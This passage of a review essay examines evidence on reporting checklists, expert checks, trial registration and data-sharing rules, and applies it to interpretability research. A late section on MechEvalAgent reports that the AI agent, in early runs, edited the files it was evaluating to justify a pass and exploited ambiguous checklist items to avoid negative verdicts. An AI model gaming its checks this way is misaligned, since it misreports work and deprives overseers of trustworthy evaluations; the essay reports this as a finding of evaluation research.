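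Before review, manuscripts in the group due to be checked adequately reported an average of 4.35 of the eight items, compared with 4.85 in the control group, even though every manuscript had a completed form. After revision, the averages were 7.01 and 5.68. After adjusting for starting scores, the check added 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Nine manuscripts in each group were revised and resubmitted. Six of the nine checked manuscripts reached the full score, and two others improved. The nine unchecked manuscripts gained four items in total, three of them at the request of ordinary reviewers.

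The journal rejected the other six manuscripts, three from each group, so they had no final score. The researchers gave each of them eight minus its starting score, because they counted rejecting a badly reported trial as an editorial success. Under this rule, a rejected manuscript that had reported two items would get a six, which is hard to defend as a measure of reporting. The result doesn't depend on this rule. Without the six manuscripts, the difference was larger, at 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). It disappeared (0.03 items) only in a worst case that assumed the rejected checked manuscripts would not have improved and the rejected unchecked ones would all have reached eight. That is very unlikely, because no revised manuscript in the unchecked group reached eight.

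The trial's size is a bigger concern. It covered 24 manuscripts at one journal, with one checker. The editors knew which group each manuscript was in, though the two scorers did not. The scores covered only the eight items the checker had asked about, so they don't measure whether the rest of each manuscript improved.

A larger trial had less clear results. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, randomly assigned 92 manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica* to ordinary review, either alone or with an extra report from a senior statistician, who checked the manuscript against the relevant guideline and listed what was missing. Assessors then rated each manuscript's overall quality from 1 to 5. The extra report raised the rating by 0.25 points, but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) included zero. Four manuscripts in the control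 group had received the extra report by mistake. When the researchers grouped manuscripts by the reviews they actually received, the difference was 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63). This second analysis is less reliable because it no longer compares the randomised groups.

Ratings improved for 43% of manuscripts with the extra report and 20% of those without it. This is the same modest effect as the quarter-point difference, though it sounds more impressive. Assessors guessed a manuscript's group correctly 62% of the time, somewhat more often than chance, and those guesses could have influenced their ratings.

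Authors followed the statistician's requests less closely than they followed ordinary reviewers' requests. Cobo and colleagues think this is because high methodological standards are difficult to meet at the end of a project. The statistician sometimes asked for more than missing facts. For example, authors who had split a numerical variable into categories were asked to check whether a different cut-off would give the same results. An interpretability reviewer who asks for a second ablation method is making a similar request, and authors may resist it for a similar reason.

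*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined the team's two *Medicina Clínica* trials and found no clear benefit from checklists. Its pooled estimate was 0.19 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.61), based on 152 manuscripts. But the trials tested different interventions, so the pooled estimate is of little use for judging either one. In one trial, the journal suggested a checklist to its usual reviewers, while in the other, a specialist worked through the guideline and wrote to the authors.

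### How the trials compare

The trials differ in who looked for missing items, when they looked, and how much pressure they could put on authors. The effects below are differences between the intervention and control groups, with 95% intervals where available.

| Trial | Who looked for missing items | When | Pressure on authors | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | The authors, using a form | At submission | Two requests for the form, but no penalty | Median of 39.5% of subitems, against 36.8% |
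| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Peer reviewers, after a reminder | During review | Any requests that reviewers chose to make | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Peer reviewers, after a reminder | During review | Any requests that reviewers chose to make | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Struthers and colleagues | The authors, using a template | While writing | None | 6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4) |
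| Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | A senior statistician | After ordinary review | Specific requests, sent with the reviews | 0.25 on a five-point scale (−0.05 to 0.54) |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | A researcher expert in CONSORT | During review | Specific requests in the editor's decision letter | 1.43 of eight items (0.31 to 2.58) |

The most obvious interpretation is that checking is what improves reporting. The clearest gain came when an expert read the manuscript and told the authors what to add, while forms and reminders did little. *BMJ Open* took part in both the reminder trials and the expert trial, so part of the comparison is within the same journal. In the expert trial, both groups had completed the form, so the form can't explain the difference between them.

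The contrast is less certain than it appears in the table. The expert check's extra 1.43 items out of eight is about 18 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 4 to 32. The interval for the reminder in the first of the two trials by Speich and colleagues extends up to 8 points. If the true effect of the expert check is near the bottom of its range and that of the reminder is near the top, the two would be about equally useful. The trials also used different guidelines and scoring rules, so the comparison is rough even in percentage points.

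The expert check also combined several steps. The checker identified the gaps, listed them, gave an example of a good answer and sent the requests through an editor who would decide whether to accept the manuscript. Any of these steps could have been essential. The 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica* included most of them and had a weaker result, but that journal had never asked authors to follow guidelines, and its assessors rated overall quality instead of counting items.

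How much a checklist improves reporting may depend a good deal on an editor's power to enforce it. At the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics*, an associate editor compared manuscripts with CONSORT and could send them back repeatedly before they moved to the next stage. According to the scoping review, 33 of 37 items reached perfect compliance. This was not a randomised trial, and a small specialist journal with a determined editor may be unusual. Hair and colleagues also point to the heavy involvement of editorial staff when they contrast their own result with reports of improvement at the *Nature* journals.

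There is therefore fairly good evidence that an unchecked form or a general reminder achieves little, but only suggestive evidence that an expert check achieves much more. No trial has tested whether a form adds anything once somebody is checking. A better trial would test this with four groups, which would get a form, a check, both or neither. Given the spread of scores at *BMJ Open*, about 65 revised manuscripts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Blanco and colleagues found.

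For interpretability, the expert trial is mainly useful as evidence about omitted details. The researchers were asked for facts they should already have known, such as how they had generated the random sequence, so the trial is much weaker evidence about missing controls.

### The cost of a check and who should do it

Checking eight items and writing the requests took the *BMJ Open* checker an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The time varied widely, but it had almost no relation to how complete the manuscript's reporting was at the start. The statistician at *Medicina Clínica* needed about 69 minutes per manuscript, 28 to read it and 41 to draft a report.

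When the ARRIVE trial began, *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on live animals. Checking them at 87 minutes each would take 7,250 hours a year, the work of just over four full-time staff. This estimate excludes manuscripts that the journal checks and then rejects, and the ARRIVE checklist has far more than eight items.

*A survey exploring biomedical editors’ perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence* (Blanco, Hren and colleagues, 2019) asked editors which policies they thought would work. Most of the 24 who replied thought a check by a trained editor or assistant would be the most effective option, but difficult to pay for and organise. They rated the two policies that relied on peer reviewers the least effective. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on whether a study was important, new and relevant, and feared that extra checking would lower the quality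 of reviews or make reviewers harder to find.

Eleven of the editors' 19 journals took the easier step of asking authors for a completed form with page numbers, but only one of those 11 had a trained editor check how complete the manuscript was. The survey is small, and only 24% of the editors invited took part. The researchers also chose editors who knew the subject, and some worked at journals that had published the relevant studies, so the editors' views are not independent of the trial evidence.

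In a survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 62% of editors and 67% of peer reviewers strongly agreed that journals must check and enforce reporting guidelines. This support doesn't mean reviewers would do the checking or publishers would pay for it. Speich and colleagues favour hiring expert reviewers, as the journal *Trials* has done.

Publishers might be more willing to pay if fuller reporting benefited them. In *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues (2019) followed up manuscripts from the *Medicina Clínica* trials. They argue that journals should include a methodologist in peer review, partly because the resulting papers attract more citations. The extra citations could come from other improvements the methodologist suggested, but a publisher would benefit either way.

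The surveyed editors also suggested reducing the work by checking only a few core items and by skipping manuscripts that the journal rejects without review. The *BMJ Open* trial did both. The journal rejected 34 of the 62 screened manuscripts before review, so waiting for that decision cut the number to check by more than half.

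## What changed at the Nature journals after their 2013 checklist

The most favourable evidence for mandatory checklists comes from *Nature* and its sister journals. *Nature* announced in *Reducing our irreproducibility* (2013) that from May 2013 authors in the life sciences would have to complete a checklist on design, statistics and materials, which included the Landis 4. Unlike *PLOS ONE* in its trial of the ARRIVE form, these journals also checked the manuscripts. Hufton (2015), in *Promoting Transparent Research Methods, Protocols and Data to Reduce Irreproducibility*, an account from inside the publisher, explains that referees could see the completed form and that editors made sure the relevant details were in the manuscript before accepting it.

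### The before-and-after study

The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research*, measured what changed after the checklist. Someone hired by the publisher selected 448 papers from the Nature journals, about half submitted before May 2013 and half after. For each one, a researcher at another institution looked for a paper on a similar topic that a different publisher released at about the same time. The researcher then blacked out names, dates and reference lists to make it hard for assessors to tell which period a paper came from.

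Two trained assessors scored each paper, and a third settled their disagreements. Before starting, assessors had to match the experts' answers on all of the Landis 4 items for three papers in a row. Of the 205 people who registered, 38 finished the training, and the scoring took 17 months. As with ARRIVE, a paper complied with an item if it stated whether the researchers had used the safeguard, so a paper stating that they had not used it also complied.

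Before May 2013, none of the 203 animal papers in the Nature journals reported all of the Landis 4. Afterwards, 31 of 189 did, or 16.4% (95% interval 11.6 to 22.6). In the other journals, one of 164 papers did before and one of 189 after. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the later Nature total as 181. *Impact of a Change in Editorial Policy at Nature Publication Group (NPG)*, an earlier conference abstract by Macleod, contains the same error.

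Full compliance, at 16.4%, was far below the group's target of 80%. Reaching that target was the study's original test of success, but before looking at any data the group replaced it with a test for any change, which it acknowledges as a limitation. The target was very demanding, because if the four items were independent, a journal would need about 95% compliance on each to reach 80% on all of them. Only 58 of the 189 later papers reported on excluded animals, so full compliance could not have exceeded 31%. Between 63% and 68% of papers complied with each of the other three items. The 16.4% therefore understates how much reporting changed.

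### Doing and disclosing

The study counted papers that reported using a safeguard separately from those that said it had not been used. After the policy began, blinding was relevant to 184 animal papers in the Nature journals. Of these, 42 reported blinding, 73 made some other statement about it, usually that it had not been done, and the rest did not mention it. Before the policy, 8 of 198 such papers reported blinding and 3 made some other statement about it.

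The last column of the table gives the share of the total rise in compliance that came from the second kind of statement.

| Safeguard | Papers that reported using it | Of the rest, papers with a statement about it | Share of the gain from such statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | 4.0% to 22.8% | 1.6% to 55.3% | 67% |
| Sample-size calculation | 2.0% to 14.8% | 1.6% to 58.4% | 79% |
| Randomisation (method described) | 1.8% to 11.2% | 8.3% to 64.2% | 84% |

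Most of the improvement thus came from authors stating that they had not used a safeguard. The figure for randomisation probably exaggerates this, because authors who said they had randomised their animals but didn't explain how would fall into the second group. The division is clearer for blinding and sample size. The NPQIP group concedes that experimental design improved much less than reporting, but argues that readers are still better off than when papers left this information out.

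Even the first column measures only what papers reported, not what happened in the laboratory. Some researchers had presumably been blinding their assessments for years and only started to mention it once a form included the question. Others may have claimed to have done more than they did. The study compared published papers without using laboratory records or the submitted forms, so it can't distinguish these possibilities from a real change in practice.

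Without the forms, we can't tell why, if editors were checking, more than a third of papers still lacked a statement about blinding. Either editors let incomplete forms through, or authors and editors thought a paper complied and the assessors disagreed. According to Macleod's abstract, agreement among the assessors themselves ranged from 72% on the method of randomisation to 90% on sample size.

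### When authors see the form

The timing of the form limits what it can change. When the policy began, authors had to complete it when their revised manuscript went back to reviewers, according to Nature Methods' *Reporting standards to enhance article reproducibility*. By 2015, they had to complete it before the first review, Hufton reports. *Nature Communications* did not make this change until 2018. Its editors had sometimes discovered serious problems late in review, after asking for more detail, according to the journal's *Reproducibility* (2018).

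Even when a paper is first submitted, its experiments are already over. It is too late to randomise the animals or to base their number on a sample-size calculation. Blinding is a partial exception, because a colleague who doesn't know which animals were in which group can rescore stored images. That may be one reason reporting of blinding rose more than reporting of the other two safeguards.

More papers reported some checks that authors could still run during revision. The share of animal papers that reported testing the assumptions behind their statistical methods rose from 9% to 27%. Among papers using cell lines, the share that reported a recent test for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, rose from 1% to 26%, while in other journals it stayed at 1%. Some laboratories may have been running these tests all along, but the rest could add them if they still had the data or the cells.

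Interpretability researchers can still run many controls, including whole-state patching, when they revise a paper. The timing problem is therefore less serious than in animal research, except for controls that require training new models or registering predictions in advance.

A checklist can also influence later projects if authors remember it when they plan them. The NPQIP study was too early to detect much of this, because it covered papers submitted within 18 months of the change, and many of those projects must have started before it. Science Editor's *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research* (2019), written by three employees of the publisher, describes a 2017 survey of the journals' authors. About a quarter of respondents said they used the checklist to a large extent beyond publishing, and 78% said to a small extent. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the groups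 must overlap or one figure is wrong. Of the respondents, 83% felt that the checklist had significantly improved the reporting of statistics in published papers.

The article gives no response rate for the survey, and people who answer a publisher's questions about reproducibility are likely to be more interested in the subject than most. Respondents' opinion of statistical reporting is also more favourable than the assessors' scores. More papers gave exact sample sizes (46% to 69% of animal papers) and said whether a common statistical test was one-sided or two-sided (46% to 71%), but reporting of full test results did not improve (23% to 21%). The article is more believable when it reports things that don't flatter the publisher, such as that many first-time authors look at the checklist only after submitting a draft, and that some complain it is too generic to be useful across the life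 sciences. Interpretability methods also differ a good deal, so a form with the same questions for probing and circuit studies would probably attract the same complaint.

### *Nature* and *Cell*

The comparison papers in the NPQIP study came from 198 journals, with *PLOS ONE* the largest single source. Few of these journals had the staff or prestige of a Nature journal, and the group warns that its results don't show an improvement relative to similar journals. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017) made a closer comparison, between *Nature* and *Cell*, in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*. *Cell* is about as prestigious as *Nature* and recommended that authors report much the same information, but it did not require a form. They took 20 consecutive papers on live mammals from each journal in early 2013 and another 20 from each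 in early 2015.

In *Nature*, the share of papers stating whether the researchers had randomised rose from 15% to 85%. The share rose from 35% to 100% for blinding and from 5% to 75% for sample-size estimation. In *Cell*, the share fell from 5% to 0% for randomisation, rose from 5% to 30% for blinding, and stayed at 0% for sample size. With 20 papers in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the increases in *Nature* are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

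*Nature*'s compliance is also much higher in Han and colleagues' study than in the NPQIP study. Han and colleagues looked only at *Nature*, used papers published when the form was well established, and gave credit for details reported in a cited article. The NPQIP assessors failed a paper if even one of its animal experiments lacked the information.

Admissions were again common. Among the *Nature* papers that complied, researchers reported in 47% that they had not randomised, in 55% that they had not blinded and in 40% that they had not estimated a sample size. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that many authors answered truthfully. This is reasonable for those who admitted omitting a safeguard, since nobody gains by doing so falsely, but it doesn't show whether the authors who claimed to have used the safeguards did use them.

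### What else could explain the improvement

Neither study assigned the policy at random. Han and colleagues thought random assignment within a journal was practically impossible, although *PLOS ONE* had by then randomised manuscripts in its own trial. The *Cell* comparison makes it unlikely that a general trend among leading journals explains the whole gain, but it can't rule out the effects of several other changes at *Nature*.

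In the same month as the checklist, the journals removed their length limits on methods sections, began commissioning statisticians to examine some papers, and encouraged authors to supply the data behind their graphs. The extra space is a plausible rival explanation for better reporting, since authors who had cut a sentence about blinding could now put it back. But it doesn't easily explain why so many authors reported that they had not blinded, which looks much more like a response to a direct question on the checklist.

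*Nature Methods* already had no length limit on its methods sections, so the checklist was its main change. If its papers improved as much as those in the other journals, extra space can't have been essential. The NPQIP paper doesn't give results for each journal, but the group's public data include 43 *Nature Methods* papers, enough for a rough comparison. The data could also show whether *Nature Neuroscience* reduced the measured difference between "before" and "after" papers. It already required a form before first review when the common policy began, so some of its "before" papers may have gone through a checklist too. If so, the study slightly underestimates the effect of having one.

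The NPQIP group's quarterly plots of compliance also suggest a wider trend. Most items seemed to be improving gradually in both sets of journals, although there were too few papers in each quarter for a firm conclusion. Sample-size reporting improved only in the Nature journals, so it is the item where the policy is most likely to have made a difference. Menke, Roelandse and colleagues (2020), in *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric for Assessing Biological and Medical*, used software to give the methods sections of more than a million papers a score out of ten. *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points in the years around the change, but it had already been rising. The researchers credit *Nature*'s checklist with speeding this up. They doubt that checklists and guidelines fully explain the slower improvement across biomedicine, and think growing awareness of good reporting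 may also have contributed.

The studies also can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of editors checking it. The publisher's employees write that monitoring by editors was "absolutely necessary" to the checklist's success. The weak result of *PLOS ONE*'s unchecked form is consistent with that, but a *Nature* editor has more leverage than most editors, because authors will do a lot of extra work to be published there. The same employees call the research on their checklist independent, which is only partly true of the NPQIP study, because one of them, Sowmya Swaminathan, sat on its management committee. The assessors worked from redacted papers and a foundation paid for the study, so Swaminathan's role is not a strong reason to distrust the scores.

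### What an admission is worth to readers

If an interpretability checklist worked as well as *Nature*'s, many more papers would include the statement "we did not test this method on a random network". This wouldn't strengthen the claims in those papers, but it would help readers distinguish them from better-supported claims.

As an invented example, suppose 40 of 100 circuit papers used a suitable null control, and 80% of their claims would survive a later test, compared with 50% of the claims in the other 60. If no paper mentions the control, a researcher who picks ten claims to build on can expect about six to survive. If every paper reports whether it used one, the researcher can pick ten claims that had the control and expect eight to survive. Overall, 62% of the claims would survive in both cases, but researchers would put less work into extending wrong ones.

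The benefit shrinks if hardly any papers ran the control, because readers then have little to choose between. It disappears for a reader who needs to know about one particular model and has only one paper on it. That reader can at most trust the claim less, and has to know how much less. Animal researchers have some guidance, because earlier work cited by the NPQIP group found that studies that don't report safeguards against bias tend to give inflated effects. For learned directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz's work similarly shows which way the error is likely to run when nobody has patched the whole state. Few other interpretability controls have such evidence, so many readers wouldn't know how to respond when a paper admits it didn't run one.

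The Nature journals' record offers authors some reassurance about answering checklists honestly. In 90 of the 182 later papers for which a sample-size calculation was relevant, the authors addressed the subject without reporting one, and these leading journals still published the papers. Authors who see such papers in print have less reason to fear answering No honestly than authors who read the warnings on the NeurIPS form. However, the study contains no rejected manuscripts, so it can't show whether such admissions hurt a paper's chances of acceptance.

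Admitting that a check was not done could be more useful in interpretability than in biology, because it shows readers which check is missing, and they can often run it themselves. A reader with the code and prompts for a patching study can run the whole-state comparison, sometimes in an afternoon, whereas nobody can blind another laboratory's finished experiment. But this depends on authors releasing the code, and the *Nature* checklist does not seem to have helped with that. Among the few animal and cell papers that relied on custom code, three of 14 supplied it before the policy and five of 24 after, or 21% both times.

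## Whether fuller reporting makes findings replicate

The Nature journals' checklist got authors to report more, but nobody seems to have measured whether a reporting checklist makes findings more likely to hold up when they are tested again. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, screened about 36,000 records for studies of interventions meant to make research more reproducible or replicable. They added search terms for reporting checklists when their early searches covered the subject poorly. They found 105 studies, 23 of which concerned a reporting guideline or a journal's policy on one. Only 15 of the 105 examined reproducibility or replicability directly, and none of those 15 tested a reporting checklist. They tested interventions such as badges for sharing data, journals' data rules and standardised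 laboratory procedures. The search ended in August 2023, and no later study seems to have tested whether reporting checklists improve replication. The NPQIP study of the Nature journals doesn't answer the question either, because its main outcome was whether papers reported the Landis 4.

One reason for the gap may be cost. If half of all findings replicate without a checklist, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% would have to repeat about 390 studies from journals with a checklist and another 390 from journals without one. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large project with many teams, managed 164 papers. Researchers would also have to define success in advance. In that project, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 criteria the teams applied. A Brazilian project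 that repeated common biomedical experiments got anything from 15% to 45% under five criteria, according to eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*

That leaves indirect evidence, which comes from attempts to repeat experiments, from trial registration and from rules on sharing data.

### Cancer experiments that nobody could repeat from the paper

Fuller reporting could make findings easier for other people to test, even if it made none of them more likely to be true. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, showed how hard testing can be without it. The team chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and tried to write a protocol for each one, but could not complete a single protocol from the paper alone (Errington, Denis and colleagues, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

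For 9% of the experiments, the team needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers and how densely the cells were growing. For about half, they rated the need for clarification as moderate or greater. In one extreme case, a paper left out how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse and on which days they had taken measurements. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no useful help or never replied. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for four experiments. Authors supplied raw data or summaries for another 58, and the team got nothing for the remaining 131.

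The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Poor reporting was only one of the reasons they did not complete the other 143. For 136 experiments, the team needed cell lines, antibodies or other materials that they could not buy, and the original authors offered to share them for only 94. Two-thirds of the protocols also needed changes once laboratory work began, even though outside reviewers had approved them. Errington and colleagues don't estimate how many experiments would have been stopped by missing detail alone.

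A checklist might not have supplied the missing details. None of the Landis 4 concerns cell density or the site of an injection, and no checklist of reasonable length could cover everything a second laboratory turns out to need. With a full protocol, authors don't have to guess which details will matter. Of the 53 papers, 35 came from the Nature journals, and all appeared before the 2013 checklist. Someone could try writing protocols from later papers in the same journals to see whether it has become easier. This would be much cheaper than repeating the experiments.

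Fuller reporting would make experiments easier to repeat, but the repeats would not necessarily succeed more often. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compares 112 effects from original experiments with the effects found when those experiments were repeated. The average fell from 5.41 standard deviations to 1.19. A few very large values inflate the original average, but a rank-based test, which such values barely affect, also found a clear difference. The effects shrank even though the replication team had already obtained whatever details the original authors would provide. Where authors provided little, the team had to fill the gaps with standard practice, so missing detail may explain some of the shrinkage, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it. Better reporting would mainly have let people discover the weak results sooner.

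### Heart trials before and after registration

In medicine, a stronger remedy than disclosure is to register a trial in a public database, stating its main outcome before researchers know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

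The likely mechanism is that a heart trial measures many things, and a team that hasn't committed to a main outcome in advance can choose the most successful one afterward. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome showed a significant benefit. If those teams had presented that measure as their main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their actual main outcome. That is close to the rate before 2000.

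Kaplan and Irvin examined several rival explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% and 64%), so later trials were not testing new drugs much more often against effective older ones, which are harder to beat. Nearly all of the treatments had already shown some promise in earlier studies, so funders had not simply run out of promising drugs.

A change in what trials measured doesn't seem to explain the decline. About half of the earlier trials used indirect measures, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, whereas most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But the decline is just as steep among trials that counted such events. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, about seven of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterwards.

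Two other explanations for the decline remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became much more involved in designing trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim registration caused the decline.

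At least 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their teams must have registered partway through. They may still have chosen their outcome measure before anyone saw the results, but the study shows only that they registered before publication.

*Comparing trials from the same period* avoids some of these problems. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, took groups of trials that reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, had already combined because they tested similar treatments. Within each group, they compared the odds ratio (OR), which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it:

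$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{OR_{\text{not registered in advance}}}{OR_{\text{registered in advance}}}$$

A result below 1 means the trials without advance registration found larger benefits. The combined result was 0.81 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.02). If registered trials of some drug gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would typically give about 0.65. The interval just includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. Differences between the teams could also explain it, because Dechartres and colleagues had too few trials to adjust for size, funding or quality.

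A recent review of exercise after knee replacement, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, also found smaller effects in trials registered in advance. Those trials had a lower risk of bias and reported dropouts and adverse events more fully. This could mean that registration improves trials or, equally, that careful researchers are more likely to register.

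### Rules on data and code

Many economics and political science journals now require authors to share their data, often with the analysis code. In *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026) tested how often outsiders could reproduce published results with such material. They drew 600 papers from 62 journals, covering 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only 144 papers (24%), and the team rebuilt the dataset for another 38 from the original sources. They tested 143 papers and reproduced the results precisely for 53.6% and at least approximately for 73.5%, where "approximately" meant effects within 15% of the original or p-values within 0.05.

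These rates apply only to papers with usable data. If the 39 untested datasets had reproduced at the same rates, outsiders could have approximately reproduced about 134 of the 600 papers, or 22%. For most of the rest, the obstacle was missing data rather than wrong calculations.

Papers from journals that required data sharing were more reproducible, as were newer papers and those in economics and political science. Data-sharing rules are common in those two fields and have spread over time, so their effect is hard to separate from those of field and age. But requiring authors to share data removes the most common obstacle to reproducing a paper, so it probably helps.

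Such rules may not make the conclusions sounder. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), teams reanalysed published results with other reasonable methods. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% remained significant and pointed in the same direction. Six independent groups then tested what predicted this robustness and found no correlation with data availability. They also found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, which suggests that the outcome of a check depends partly on who does it.

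*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* tested 164 papers, also from 2009 to 2018, against fresh evidence and found no significant change in the replication rate by year of publication (p = 0.14). Newer papers were therefore easier to reproduce but not detectably more likely to replicate. With so few papers per year, the study could have missed a modest improvement, so it can't show that openness has no effect. But it doesn't support the expectation that data sharing alone will raise replication rates.

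### Disclosure, artefacts and commitments

These remedies differ from a reporting checklist, which requires authors to state what they did. A data or code rule requires them to share something that other people can inspect and run. Registration requires them to make a commitment that limits what they can do once they see the results.

The difference matters when researchers try several analyses. Suppose someone measures the effect of patching a component with five different metrics, and that the component in fact does nothing. If each metric has a 5% chance of giving an impressive score by luck, and the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is

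$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

Real metrics computed on the same prompts are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The researcher could publish the impressive score and truthfully state on a checklist which metric the paper used. With shared code, a reader could compute the other four metrics. Committing to one metric in advance would bring the risk back down to 5%.

In 23 of the 30 earlier heart trials, the paper specified a primary outcome, so most of the teams would have satisfied a checklist item asking for one. But they had not named it publicly beforehand. An item asking how many outcomes or metrics a team tried would come closer to the problem, though it would rely on the team's memory and honesty.

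A checklist could also include the other remedies. CONSORT already includes an item on where readers can find the protocol, and an interpretability checklist could require links to the code and any registered prediction. Such items are worth including, but they would help only if someone opened the links and used the code or prediction to check the finding.

Registration would also be harder to enforce in interpretability than in medicine. A heart trial takes years and enrols thousands of patients, so its team can't easily run it in secret and register it afterwards. But a researcher can finish a patching experiment in minutes and then register the result as a prediction. Interpretability researchers also don't face the penalties that medical researchers can face for failing to register a trial. Registration would work best for tests that the researcher can't run yet, such as a prediction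 about a model that a developer has not released or about prompts that someone else is holding back. Exploratory work, in which researchers don't know what they are looking for, would need a separate test on new data to confirm its findings.

Artefacts are a more natural fit, since most interpretability experiments consist of code. But running someone else's code takes time, and reviewers seldom do it.

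### An AI agent that reruns interpretability research

*The Story is Not the Science* describes an attempt to have an AI agent do this work. The agent, MechEvalAgent, was built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers gave it 30 research outputs, 10 from published human projects and 20 produced by another AI agent. Half of those 20 repeated well-known results, and the rest addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

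MechEvalAgent received the code and data along with the write-up. It used a yes-or-no checklist to assess whether the conclusions matched the results, whether the code ran, and whether the finding held in at least one new case. It also repeated the experiments in a fresh session without access to the report, so that it could not copy the published numbers. A separate agent then compared the two sets of results, allowing a difference of up to 5%.

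More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, but this figure overstates the problem. The failures include duplicated code, which is untidy but doesn't prevent anyone from reproducing a result, and human judges agreed with the agent about duplication only 30–40% of the time. The researchers also ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

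Some of the individual faults are more worrying than the total. One AI-generated project reported 0.66 as the correlation used to judge a circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the write-up did not mention. A human project on erasing concepts from language models was missing the code for the paper's experiments on probing and on resistance to attacks. In another human project, a notebook file was invalid and would not open.

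Three human judges assessed the same outputs with the same list, also ran the code, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. One of the 20 it missed was a neuron's score of +0.13, which the write-up presented as an average over all the tasks but which came from only one translation task. The judges took 2.2 hours per output on average, and 3.35 hours for the human projects. The agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated work and about an hour for human projects.

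The comparison has serious limits. All three judges were co-authors of the paper. Only one of them assessed each output, so it is unknown how often two judges would have agreed with each other. That makes it hard to say whether the agent's agreement with them, just above 80%, is good. The same judges rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped to create the agent and could see whose explanations they were rating.

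The 51 extra problems are uncertain too. Some reflect different readings of an item, such as the one on duplicated code, rather than faults the judges overlooked. The paper's appendix also gives average numbers of problems that only the agent found, and these add up to about 137 across the 30 outputs rather than 51. That is nearly the total the agent and the judges found between them, so one of the two counts must be wrong or mislabelled.

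The agent also tended to be lenient. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking to justify a pass, until the researchers restricted its access. They noticed that it used ambiguities in the list to avoid negative verdicts. Newer models may behave better, but a conference that relied on such an agent would need to check for this. Because AI agents produced two-thirds of the outputs, the failure rates don't generalize to interpretability papers. All 20 AI-generated outputs failed the item on statistical uncertainty, for instance, compared with four of the ten human projects.

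### Checking a form against the text alone

In the part of the study most relevant to checklists, the researchers limited what the agent had to work with. One version saw only the final report, and another saw the code but could not run it. Agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on yes-or-no items, so the restricted versions were not just guessing. They marked too many items as failed, particularly those on replication and on whether findings held in new cases. The 45% therefore shows that a checker who can't see the evidence and must answer yes or no gives poor answers, not that a reader of the text would miss half of the problems. The judges had run the code themselves, which further favoured the version that could also run it.

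Conference reviewers who compare a completed form with a paper would be in much the same position as the version that saw only the report. They could check whether the authors name their ablation method and give an interval for the faithfulness score. They could also catch a conclusion that the paper's own figures contradict, like the one in the report on the circuit with −4.2% performance. But they could not discover the unreported limit of 20 examples or the missing scripts. If the authors falsely wrote "All code is available" in both the form and the paper, the reviewers would see no discrepancy.

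Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "not checked" to an item that requires running code. If they had to choose between pass and fail, they would either penalize authors for what they could not see or, more probably when busy, approve claims that nobody had tested. Allowing "not checked" would also let readers see which items somebody had verified.

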